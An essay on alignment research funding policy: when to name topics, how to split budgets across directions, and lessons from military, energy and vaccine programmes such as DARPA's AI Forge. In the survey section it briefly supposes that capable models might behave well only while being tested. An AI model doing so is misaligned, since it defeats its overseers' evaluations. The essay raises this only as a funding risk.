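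These tests leave some doubt. The margins of error are wide, and under the most cautious assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of the gap in military contracts and venture capital. One of the four economists also worked for the Air Force. The open programme was new, so there had been little time for companies to become dependent on its grants, although nearly all its applicants in 2020 were still newcomers.

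Howell and colleagues think the open grants worked because companies knew of uses for their products that the military had not considered. A small grant let a company look for a customer inside the Air Force and then show investors that a large buyer was interested. The effect on military contracts was larger among companies outside the aerospace and defence industry, which fits this explanation.

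Alignment funders can expect some of the same benefit, because a specialist in cryptography or statistics may have a technique the funder has never heard of. But the Air Force companies were adapting products they already sold or planned to sell, and they had a rich potential customer, while few alignment researchers have such a product or customer.

Venture capital and patents count as success for an air force that wants a strong industrial base, but in alignment they could be signs of capability spillovers. An open call will tend to attract projects with commercial uses because companies and universities already have people working on them. An alignment funder that runs a fully open call therefore needs reviewers who will reject good research that mainly makes AI more powerful.

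The results also don't show that funders should avoid naming topics. The US Department of Energy runs similar grants with topics as broad as solar hardware and software, and Howell's earlier research found large benefits from those grants. The Air Force ran into trouble because its topics were so narrow that they described a product.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder that lists topics hopes to persuade researchers to work on something they would not otherwise have chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used NIH grants to estimate how much this costs. Scientists propose their own subjects for most NIH grants, but the agency also publishes requests for applications on subjects it has chosen. Myers compared the agency's subjects with scientists' earlier work and examined how the amount of money offered affected who applied.

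He found that scientists needed a large amount of expected funding to change the direction of their work even slightly. A new subject may require them to learn new methods, find collaborators and give up a lead in their current field, and they may prepare for the change and still not win the grant.

Targeting may still be worthwhile despite that cost. Suppose a funder has £6m, and researchers will do £1m projects on subjects of their own choice but need £1.5m to work on the funder's. The funder can support six projects of the first kind or four of the second. Targeting is worthwhile if each of the four is worth at least 50 per cent more than each of the six would have been. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

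For alignment, it matters a great deal where researchers move from. A grant that persuades a computer security specialist to work on alignment adds a researcher to the field, while one that persuades someone to leave scalable oversight for interpretability adds only the difference in value between the two projects, which the funder may misjudge. Alignment is a small field with fewer researchers to spare than medical research, so a large targeted call is more likely to take them from other useful work.

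Researchers can also respond by redescribing their work without changing it. Someone who has studied how models represent grammar can call their next project on grammar a step towards detecting deception. The funder then receives many applications on its chosen topic and may conclude that the call has redirected the field. It can check this better by comparing each successful applicant's plan with their last few papers, as Myers did with scientists' earlier subjects.

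### When neutral procurement costs more

Governments face a similar choice when they buy electricity from new wind and solar plants. They can hold one auction open to every technology or a separate auction for each. Natalia Fabra and Juan-Pablo Montero showed in *Technology-Neutral versus Technology-Specific Procurement* (2023) that the single auction can cost the buyer more, even though the lowest bids win regardless of technology.

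Suppose a government wants ten power plants and holds an auction that pays every winner the price of the most expensive winning bid. Wind companies can build as many plants as the government wants for £20m each. Solar companies have sites for only six, and the government doesn't know whether a solar plant costs £10m or £30m. Assume companies bid what the plants cost them.

| | If solar plants cost £10m | If solar plants cost £30m |
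|---|---|---|
| One auction for all ten plants | £200m | £200m |
| Separate auctions for six solar and four wind plants | £140m | £260m |

If solar is cheap, six solar and four wind plants win the open auction, but the solar companies receive the wind price and make £60m in profit, which the government would save by holding separate auctions. If solar is expensive, the government buys ten wind plants in the open auction, while separate auctions commit it to six overpriced solar plants. A government that cares only about its own spending should hold separate auctions if it thinks cheap solar is more likely than not.

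The answer changes if the government also counts the companies' profits as a benefit to the country. The £60m overpaid to cheap solar companies is then a transfer from taxpayers, whereas the £60m spent on unnecessarily expensive plants is wasted. If each pound of tax costs the economy an extra 30p, overpaying does £18m of harm and buying the wrong plants does £78m. The government would have to be more than 81 per cent sure that solar was cheap to justify holding separate auctions.

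Fabra and Montero concluded that neither approach is always better. The choice depends on how much the buyer knows about costs, how expensive public money is, and how much competition there is. Weak competition is a particular problem for separate auctions, because bidders can ask for more when a category has only two or three of them. Fabra and Montero illustrated the theory with data on renewable energy in Spain.

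Only part of this argument applies to alignment funding. Most research grants cover each project's own costs instead of paying everyone the same price, so overpayment is a smaller problem. A unit of electricity is also worth about the same whether it comes from wind or sun, while a theorem and an interpretability tool are not interchangeable. But the warning about knowledge still applies, because a funder that reserves money for a research direction is relying on its own understanding of that direction's value. The less it knows, the more money the reservation is likely to waste.

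### AI Forge

AI Forge, an American programme for university research, is the clearest current example of a government naming topics close to alignment. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation announced it on 1 June 2026. They developed it with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026), or CAISSI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

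The idea of a programme like this already existed. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, urged the federal government to name its research priorities and set up a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Like Trout, he expected companies to underinvest in research with no immediate commercial use. A month later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which became AI Forge's three headings.

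DARPA and its partners then chose the topics. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the 15 challenges that resulted, five under each heading. DARPA does not mention universities as attending the workshop, although only universities can lead the projects. It asked universities about their abilities and interests in June, when it published the list.

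According to DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), the challenges need public money because they "lack immediate commercial applications". Matthew Marge, who runs the programme, put it more strongly in his slides for an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026): "the market will not solve this organically".

That is convincing for some of the 15 challenges and doubtful for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work across several levels of military secrecy without leaking anything. But frontier labs already pay for a good deal of interpretability research, and they have strong reasons to stop attackers from manipulating their products. The companies at the workshop also had a stake in which topics the government chose. DARPA tells them the programme will let them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent", so some of the challenges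 may be work the companies wanted done anyway.

A list can also settle questions that researchers might prefer to leave open. One of the June challenges concerned continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. The report "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and calls for research on making it secure. Researchers who thought the military should avoid such systems would have had trouble making that case in a proposal. If the research succeeded, it would also have a capability spillover, because it would remove an obstacle to using more adaptable AI.

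DARPA planned to revise the list every six months to keep up with the technology. The second cycle has nine challenges under four headings, listed in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website.

| Heading | Challenges in June 2026 | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| AI interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| AI control | 5 | 3 |
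| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | None | 2 |

The new heading, AI assurance, is partly a rearrangement. One of its two challenges, checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, resembles a June challenge under interpretability. The other, justifying continued trust in a system used on a military mission, closely resembles one of the June control challenges. A challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out their own research is closer to being new, since the June control challenges included automated science only as an example.

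Continual learning and compromised training data no longer have their own challenges, although the broader new titles could cover both. GovSignals gives no reason for the changes. Fewer and broader topics would be a sensible response to the Air Force evidence, but the organisers may just have wanted to spread a small number of projects across fewer topics.

DARPA's AI Forge awards are modest by the standards of frontier AI. In its June notice to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3m or more and lasting up to 12 months. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5m, including staff and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Computing and access to models are additional.

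In the first cycle, each university could submit only one idea, addressing one challenge. This limit keeps the number of applications manageable, but it leaves part of the selection to university administrators, who may choose the best-known professor over the most useful project. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions. If each submitted an idea and DARPA made ten awards, fewer than 8 per cent would succeed, and at least five of the original 15 challenges would get no project.

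There are no known awards. The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, when GovSignals still showed no active projects, and DARPA's programme page did not mention any awards in late October. It is too early to judge the research, but the timetable already looks awkward because a project lasts 12 months and the organisers may revise the list twice before it finishes. Myers's results suggest that researchers give up a lot to change subject. Few will do that for a topic that might be dropped from the list in six months, so the people best placed to apply are those already working on it.

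Frequent revision does let the organisers drop a poor topic quickly, and AI is changing fast enough for some topics to go out of date within a year. They could keep that advantage and still give researchers some security by revising the details every six months and promising to keep the broad problems for several years.

### Two longer lists

The Alignment Project has a much wider agenda than AI Forge. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for projects on how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or on how to design systems that do not attempt them. Almost any alignment research could fit under one of these questions.

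The institute then breaks the two questions into smaller ones for each academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It tells researchers to go straight to their own field and welcomes projects that are not on the list. Some subjects get more detail because the institute and its collaborators have worked on them more, and it warns readers that a longer entry doesn't mean higher priority. Some readers will probably assume it does anyway, since applicants look for any hint of what a funder wants.

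Sorting questions by discipline is a good way to deal with the funder and applicants knowing different things. An expert in game theory may not know which alignment problems involve game theory, and the institute's staff may not know the latest methods in that field. The list gives the expert a starting point but leaves the choice of approach to them. It also makes it easier for researchers to move into alignment, because they can use the skills they already have.

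Coefficient Giving took an approach between these two programmes. In February 2025 it published a request for proposals in technical AI safety that covered 21 research areas in five groups, and it expected to spend about $40m over five months. Many of the areas described particular kinds of experiment, such as testing whether a model will pretend to share its trainers' aims. Others were much looser, including one for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Researchers could start with a statement of about 300 words, so they could find out with little effort whether an unusual idea interested the foundation.

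| | AI Forge, second cycle | Alignment Project | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How topics are set out | Nine challenges under four headings | Two broad goals, with questions for each discipline | 21 areas in five groups |
| Main purpose | National security | Risks from misaligned AI | Technical AI safety |
| Room for other ideas | Within a published challenge | Projects outside the list are welcome | Several loosely defined areas, including moonshots |

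How restrictive a call is depends more on how its topics are worded than on how many there are. Coefficient Giving's 21 areas left more room than AI Forge's nine because some of the 21 were almost open-ended. Schmidt Sciences, another charitable funder, asks in its alignment agenda, "What is misalignment, and how much do we see today?" A philosopher and an experimenter could both propose an answer to that, whereas a request for a particular kind of monitoring software would exclude the philosopher.

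None of these programmes can yet show that its list led to better research than an open call would have. Coefficient Giving could have spent its $40m on many of the same people without listing research areas, since it already knew most of the organisations working on alignment in 2025. Its list was more likely to make a difference among academics who had never applied before.

### When to name a topic

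A funder has the strongest case for naming a topic when it can explain why the topic is neglected. For example, research on how to detect rare, catastrophic failures brings a lab few customers and may be hard to publish. Naming the topic tells researchers that they can build a career on it, provided the funding lasts. But if experts have tried a topic and found it unpromising, naming it will mainly attract people who need the money. To distinguish between these cases, the funder can ask a few researchers why they don't work on the topic.

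Naming a topic also makes sense when someone is known to need the result. The AI Security Institute tests models and could tell researchers where its tests fall short. It could specify a deliverable in detail because its own staff would use it and soon notice if it didn't work. A foundation that doesn't test models itself has less basis for such detail, unless it writes the call with someone who does.

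Kraprayoon suggested matching the type of funding to how mature a technology is, with small, fast grants for fundamental research and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if someone develops it) where the technical milestones are clear. By the same reasoning, a call for proposals can become more specific as researchers learn what a solution would look like, and most alignment research has not reached that point.

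Naming a topic does little good when the field already favours it. If labs, foundations and universities are all hiring interpretability researchers, another call for interpretability will mostly raise salaries or move people between employers. Funders are still strongly tempted to name popular topics, because they attract many good applications and well-known grantees. These results show that the topic was easy to fund, but they are weak evidence of what the call added.

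A funder can test how specific to be rather than rely on general arguments. Like the Air Force, it could divide its budget between an open call and a list of topics, have the same reviewers score both, and track the applicants who narrowly missed funding. It should also record what each applicant had worked on in the previous two years. If nearly everyone who won money for a listed topic was already working on it, the list redirected hardly anyone. The comparison would cost almost nothing beyond the grants, and other alignment funders could use the results.

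## Dividing a budget among research directions

A funder ends up giving some research directions more money than others, however it words its calls for proposals. The best-developed argument for funding several at once comes from weapons development, where engineers could test each approach and drop the ones that failed. Whether this argument holds for alignment depends mainly on how likely the directions are to fail together and how much more each could achieve with extra funding.

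### Starting several approaches and cutting later

The US Air Force often had to choose between aircraft designs before anyone knew which would work. The economist Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, which advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued for starting several projects at once when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. Early tests would show which projects to drop before the expensive work began.

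Nelson published a fuller version in 1961 with an example about a fighter aircraft, which Scherer worked through again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). Each prototype costs $10m and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50m and 20 months to finish. A poor design can also be made to work, but needs another $100m and 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes and then finishes one design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

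With n prototypes at once, the chance that all are poor is 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ, and the expected time in months is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
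| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If each month costs $1m, three prototypes are better still. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the plan in the last row, which is the cheapest but slowest. It would be the best plan in the table if a month cost less than about $0.5m.

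Scherer also found that a funder should back more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment. But alignment lacks a good prototype test, and the argument for backing more approaches is much weaker without one.

Suppose a funder is considering three directions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being sound. A sound direction that receives most of the budget succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and an unsound one never does. Choosing a direction at random gives an 18 per cent chance of success. That chance would rise to 39 per cent if a round of small grants showed for certain which directions were sound, and to 26 per cent if the results were right only 70 per cent of the time. Better tests of a direction, such as trials with planted flaws, could therefore be worth as much to a funder as another direction to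 choose from.

### The Manhattan Project's rival methods

In May 1942, according to Scherer, American officials were backing five ways to produce material for an atomic bomb and expected each to cost about $100m. Three of them separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Gaseous diffusion forced a uranium gas through very fine barriers, electromagnetic separation used magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, and centrifuges spun the gas at high speed. The other two made plutonium in reactors, one with graphite and one with heavy water. Officials later added a fourth way of separating uranium, thermal diffusion.

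Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what the government had spent on most of these by the end of 1945.

| Method | Spending | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512m | Helped enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and became the main method after the war |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478m | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, but had mostly shut down by the end of 1946 |
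| Graphite reactors | $390m | Made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water plants | $27m | Insurance against the failure of the graphite reactors |
| Thermal diffusion | $16m | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants, then closed in 1945 |
| Centrifuges | Not listed separately | Officials cancelled the plant in November 1942 |

The Manhattan Project spent relatively little on the approaches that contributed nothing to the bombs. The heavy water plants cost about 1.4 per cent of the $1.9bn total, and officials abandoned centrifuges before building a full-scale plant. Most of the money went to methods that worked, though they cost far more than planned. Gaseous diffusion alone cost five times the 1942 estimate.

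Officials could easily have chosen the wrong method if they had picked only one early on. Their rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, and in December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites. The separation plants also turned out to be more useful together. None could produce enough highly enriched uranium in time by itself, so engineers passed partly enriched uranium from one plant to the next.

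The centrifuge was a good idea that engineers of the time could not make work. Scherer notes that it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Better tools could likewise make an abandoned alignment direction practical, which is another reason to require failed groups to publish what went wrong.

The Manhattan Project's managers had two advantages over alignment funders. They could weigh the enriched uranium that each plant produced, and in wartime they could pay to take several methods to full scale. A foundation with a fixed budget has to drop research directions sooner and with less evidence.

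### Operation Warp Speed

The American government used the same approach in May 2020, when it launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up work on COVID-19 vaccines. It backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the federal government's auditors, officials chose different technologies so that a problem with one would not make the whole programme fail. The funding figures in the table come from GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

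| Technology | Company | Committed by 14 March 2021 | Authorised in the US by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | $6.0bn | Yes |
| Messenger RNA | Moderna | $5.3bn | Yes |
| Viral vector | Janssen | $2.1bn | Yes |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | $1.6bn | No |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | $2.2bn | No |
| Protein | Novavax | $1.6bn | No |

The three vaccines without authorisation accounted for $5.4bn, or more than a quarter of the money for the six companies. American regulators authorised Novavax's vaccine in July 2022, long after the worst of the emergency. They never authorised AstraZeneca's, although many other countries used it.

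These sums are commitments, so they overstate what the government stood to lose. Pfizer was due $2bn for 100 million doses only once it had a working vaccine, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*. Other companies received development money whether or not they succeeded, including Merck, whose vaccine the government supported outside Operation Warp Speed. Merck dropped the vaccine in January 2021 because it didn't protect people well enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

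GAO considered protein the only proven technology of the three, since existing vaccines against hepatitis B and tetanus used it. The other two had never been used in a licensed vaccine, yet all three early successes came from them. If officials had insisted on proven technology, the United States would have waited much longer for a vaccine.

The portfolio was less varied than it looked, because all six vaccines taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had not protected people, all six would have failed. Scientists had good reasons to expect it to work, and large trials could show within months whether they were right. Different directions in alignment research also share assumptions, but researchers have no trial that would quickly reveal a false one.

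### Correlation and returns to scale

If a funder has enough money to give each of three directions a 10 per cent chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 27.1 per cent.

Suppose instead that all three depend on the same assumption, such as that a model's internal workings reveal what it intends to do. If the assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each direction has a 20 per cent chance of success if it is, each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³), or 24.4 per cent. If the assumption has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, and each direction has a 50 per cent chance of success if it is, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17.5 per cent.

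| How the three directions are related | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 27.1% |
| Shared assumption that holds half the time | 10% | 24.4% |
| Shared assumption that holds one time in five | 10% | 17.5% |

Suppose three independent research directions each have a 10 per cent chance of success with a third of the budget. Funding all three gives about a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If one direction would have a 35 per cent chance with the whole budget, the funder should concentrate its money there. If it would have only a 20 per cent chance, the funder should split the money among all three. The funder therefore has to estimate how far the directions tend to succeed or fail together (their correlation) and how much a direction's chances improve as its budget grows (its returns to scale).

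Correlation between directions makes concentration more attractive, because spreading the money achieves less. A single bet needs a chance of success above 27.1 per cent to be worthwhile when directions are independent, but only above 17.5 per cent in the last row of the table. However, more funding can't make a false assumption true. If a direction depends on an assumption with a 20 per cent chance of holding, its own chance of success can't exceed 20 per cent, however large its budget, so the 35 per cent bet would not be available.

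The better response to a doubtful shared assumption is to add a direction that doesn't depend on it. Suppose the funder already supports two directions from the middle row of the table, which together have an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. A third of the same kind would raise that to 24.4 per cent. An independent direction would raise it by the same amount with only a 7.8 per cent chance of success. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) similarly reports that start-up investors can gain from adding a weakly correlated group of companies, even if those companies are less likely to succeed.

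In the same model of venture capital, choosing better projects helps less when the projects are correlated. In the last row of the table, raising each direction's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent when the assumption holds would raise the portfolio's chance of success only from 17.5 to 19.8 per cent. This is a good reason to take seriously OpenAI's call for independent research that would still be useful if today's main methods stop working.

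Scoring applications one at a time won't reveal correlation between them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, faced this problem in 2018. It had a budget of $140m and was considering 16 projects that would have cost $390m and used five kinds of technology, according to *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*. If it had funded the highest-scoring projects until the money ran out, it might have bought several versions of one technology. Its analysts instead looked for the set of projects with the highest combined value.

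Alignment research has had too few clear successes and failures for anyone to measure from past results whether different directions tend to succeed or fail together. A funder can still ask what would have to be true for each direction to work, and count how many of its grants depend on the same assumption. Projects with different methods may share one. For example, debate between AI systems and human review of an AI agent's actions both fail if people can't recognise a correct explanation.

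Independent teams can easily settle on the same approach, because in many fields the possible approaches to a problem are public knowledge, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out.

A funder can learn about returns to scale by asking applicants what they would do with half the money and with twice as much. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, but their plans are still informative. A theorist who would use the second half of the money to hire another theorist probably has steady or falling returns. A team that couldn't train a large enough model with half the money needs a minimum grant, and anything smaller would be mostly wasted.

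### When alignment needs several partial solutions

The chance that at least one direction succeeds is the right figure only if one success would be enough. One was enough for vaccines, since any one good vaccine could have protected most people. Alignment may be different. For example, a better training method is hard to trust without a separate way to check the result.

If alignment needs two or three of the directions to succeed, the same assumptions give very different answers:

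| How the budget is spent | At least one succeeds | At least two succeed | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent directions | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three that share an assumption that holds half the time | 24.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| Three that share an assumption that holds one time in five | 17.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| The whole budget on one direction | 35% | 0% | 0% |

When a funder needs several successes, the order of the first three rows reverses. It helps if the directions tend to succeed together, because success in one makes success in the others more likely. The large bet goes from best to worthless unless somebody else pays for the other parts.

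If every part is essential, a funder should also look for the weakest one. Suppose alignment needs three parts that independently have a 60, 60 and 10 per cent chance of being ready, which gives a 3.6 per cent chance of having all three. Adding 10 percentage points to one of the stronger parts raises that chance to 4.2 per cent. Adding them to the weakest part doubles it to 7.2 per cent, so the next grant would be better spent there than on the most promising direction.

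Partial solutions can also work as layers, so that one catches what another misses. Three checks that each catch 70 per cent of dangerous actions would together catch 97.3 per cent if their mistakes were independent. If a model could fool all three in the same way, the second and third checks would add very little. Variety is therefore valuable among layers, even though it helps for parts to succeed or fail together when all of them are needed.

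Researchers disagree about which of these descriptions fits alignment. A funder may have to act before they agree, but it can still write down which description it is assuming. A foundation that describes its grants as layers but chooses them as rival attempts at a complete solution will probably fund too little work on how the layers fit together.

### What 53 specialists thought was promising

Expert opinion is the obvious source for the probabilities in these calculations. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided research on AI reliability and security, a broader field than alignment, into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas they knew well, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

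O'Brien and colleagues asked the researchers to rate their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first statement measured importance, and said that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10bn of damage. The second measured tractability, and said that an extra $10m over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings for each statement. This table shows some of them.

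| Rank | Area | Score | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 19.70 | 9 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 18.59 | 16 |
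| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 14.35 | 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 11.80 | 11 |
| 60 | Analysing features and circuits inside models | 10.86 | 6 or 7 |

The exact order of the top areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the first one. All three gave it a 5, and if one had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third. The high rankings of monitoring AI agents and finding hidden abilities are better supported, because more people rated them and largely agreed.

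Raters disagreed much more about other areas, and most about building AI systems whose design allows proofs of safety, the approach behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The 12 experts who rated this area gave it middling averages, but their ratings typically differed from those averages by about 1.7 points, compared with about half a point for finding hidden abilities. Some considered it among the best areas and others among the worst. Averages hide this disagreement, so they may mislead a funder looking for one big success, who might prefer a direction that half the experts think is excellent to one that they all think is fairly good.

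The ranking also doesn't account for the risk that projects in different areas fail for the same reason. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, so a funder that worked down the list would fund many projects that rely on tests to show how a model will behave outside them. If capable models learn to behave well only when they are being tested, many of these projects could fail together.

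A high score also doesn't show what a funder's next pound would achieve. The tractability question comes close because it was about extra money, but it covered only one amount, on top of early 2025 funding. If other funders have since paid for the obvious projects in an area, the next £1m will probably achieve less there. To judge that, a funder would need recent figures for the people and money in each direction as well as the ratings.

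Low tractability scores are just as ambiguous. Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this probably need larger, multi-year programmes. That would imply increasing returns to scale, but raters would have given the same low score to a problem they thought no amount of money could solve. A follow-up survey could distinguish these cases by asking how tractable each area would be with $10m and with $100m.

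There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey's rankings. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did rated only their own specialities, about five areas each on average. Some areas may therefore have scored higher because the people rating them were more generous. The survey is also old for such a fast-moving field. It did not rank tests of whether AI can automate AI research, because too few people rated them.

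The survey is more useful for deciding which directions deserve a closer look than for setting their budgets. A funder could ask raters to give probabilities, say which directions would fail together, and divide an imaginary budget. The answers would still be guesses, but they would bear directly on how to divide the real budget.

### How deadlines change the division

A research direction that needs ten years to produce results is worth little to a funder that expects dangerous AI systems in three. Short timelines favour evaluations, monitoring tools and other work that can be useful soon, while longer ones give theory and new ways of building AI time to succeed. Most funders can't be confident whether timelines are short or long.

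Suppose a funder can afford two independent projects. A quick project has a 20 per cent chance of success within three years and no chance after that. A slow project can't succeed within three years but has a 40 per cent chance within ten. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds in time.

| Projects | Three-year deadline | Ten-year deadline | 40% chance that the deadline is three years |
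|---|---|---|---|
| Two quick | 36% | 36% | 36.0% |
| One of each | 20% | 52% | 39.2% |
| Two slow | 0% | 64% | 38.4% |

With these numbers, funding one quick project and one slow one is best if the funder thinks the chance of the short deadline is between 37.5 and 50 per cent. That range is narrow, and the advantage within it is small. A stronger argument for the mixture is that it limits the damage from a bad forecast. At worst, the mixture falls 16 percentage points short of the best choice, compared with 28 points for two quick projects and 36 for two slow ones.

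Slow projects also have to start early. If the deadline is ten years away, a funder can begin a three-year project in the seventh year and still finish in time, but a ten-year project has to begin now. A funder with a steady income therefore has a reason to start some slow work even if it thinks the deadline is probably near. AI systems that can do research might shorten slow projects, though they would probably speed up mathematics more than experiments that need people or scarce computers.

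A longer deadline also makes it cheaper to try many ideas, because the funder can stop after a success. Scherer gives an example in which each project has a 5 per cent chance of success and the funder wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least one succeeds. With one round of funding, it would have to start 59 projects at once. With six rounds, the cheapest plan is to start 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. The funder would then pay for about 23 projects on average.

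This saving depends on the funder being able to recognise a success at the end of a round. If it has to wait for a much more capable model to find out whether a method works, it learns little more from six rounds than from one.

### Whether a portfolio starves every direction

Critics of portfolios argue that splitting a limited budget leaves every direction too small to succeed. Even if the Alignment Project spent its whole fund of just over £27m on its 60 grants, they would average only about £450,000. That is enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two, but not to build a lasting organisation or train a large model. Researchers on short grants also spend much of their time looking for the next one, and the best may leave for a frontier lab. If every direction then produces weak results, the funder can't tell whether the ideas were bad or the grants were too small.

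This objection is right about any direction that needs a minimum amount of money. If useful work on a direction costs at least £5m, a funder with £12m can afford two, and dividing the money among six would achieve almost nothing. But the minimum varies. A few mathematicians can make progress on a small grant, and Canada kept its neural network researchers in touch with one another for a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Equal grants would give the mathematicians more than they could use and the experimenters too little.

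Nelson wanted the Air Force to spread its money while tests were cheap and then put most of it into the design that did best, so his argument doesn't require equal or permanent grants. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes a similar plan, in which managers continue two or more approaches only until they can make a clear choice. An alignment funder could do the same by spending perhaps a third of its money on first grants and keeping the rest for directions that pass tests agreed in advance. A funder that renews every small grant at the same size pays for a portfolio but loses much of the benefit of having one.

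A funder can add variety to the field as a whole without diversifying its own grants. If labs and foundations already pay for plenty of interpretability and evaluation work, a smaller foundation can put all its money into one neglected direction. This only works if funders tell each other what they support and when they plan to stop. Otherwise, several could choose the same neglected direction, or all could leave it to someone else.

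## Making one large bet, and knowing when to stop it

A funder that puts most of its money into one research direction can either hire a programme director to pay outside teams or fund an organisation that employs the researchers itself. The choice matters most if the bet goes badly, because a programme director's projects are much easier to end than an organisation.

### Two ways to organise a large bet

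DARPA and the agencies that copied it give unusual power to individual programme directors. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four features of this "ARPA model". The agency is exempt from many government rules on hiring and contracts. Its directors design their own programmes, choose projects without having to follow reviewers' scores, and manage those projects closely.

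Directors usually come from universities or companies and leave after three to five years, so they have less reason to protect a programme for the sake of their careers. At ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, a director may spend the first half of a three-year term designing a programme, which might then give ten teams $3m each. The teams work for universities and companies, so if the agency ends a project, they lose a grant but usually keep their jobs.

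Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits research with measurable goals. One ARPA-E programme, for example, would only fund electricity storage that could plausibly cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. They thought the model was a poor fit for an American project to revolutionise understanding of the brain, since nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. Alignment as a whole has the same problem, but a narrower target such as finding planted flaws would fit. The evidence for the model is weaker than its reputation suggests, and that reputation depends heavily on a few famous DARPA successes such as the internet. Azoulay, Fuchs and their two co-authors had worked on an official review of ARPA-E.

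A dedicated research organisation employs its own scientists and engineers for years at a time. This suits work that needs many specialists in constant contact, which universities find hard to arrange. Some of these organisations are designed to be temporary. Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed "focused research organisations" in *Nature* in 2022, each of which would finish one defined project within several years. Most dedicated research organisations have no planned end date. If a main funder withdraws, the whole staff may lose their jobs, so the leaders have a strong reason to argue for more time and the funder has to be very sure before it refuses.

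### Long grants and short ones

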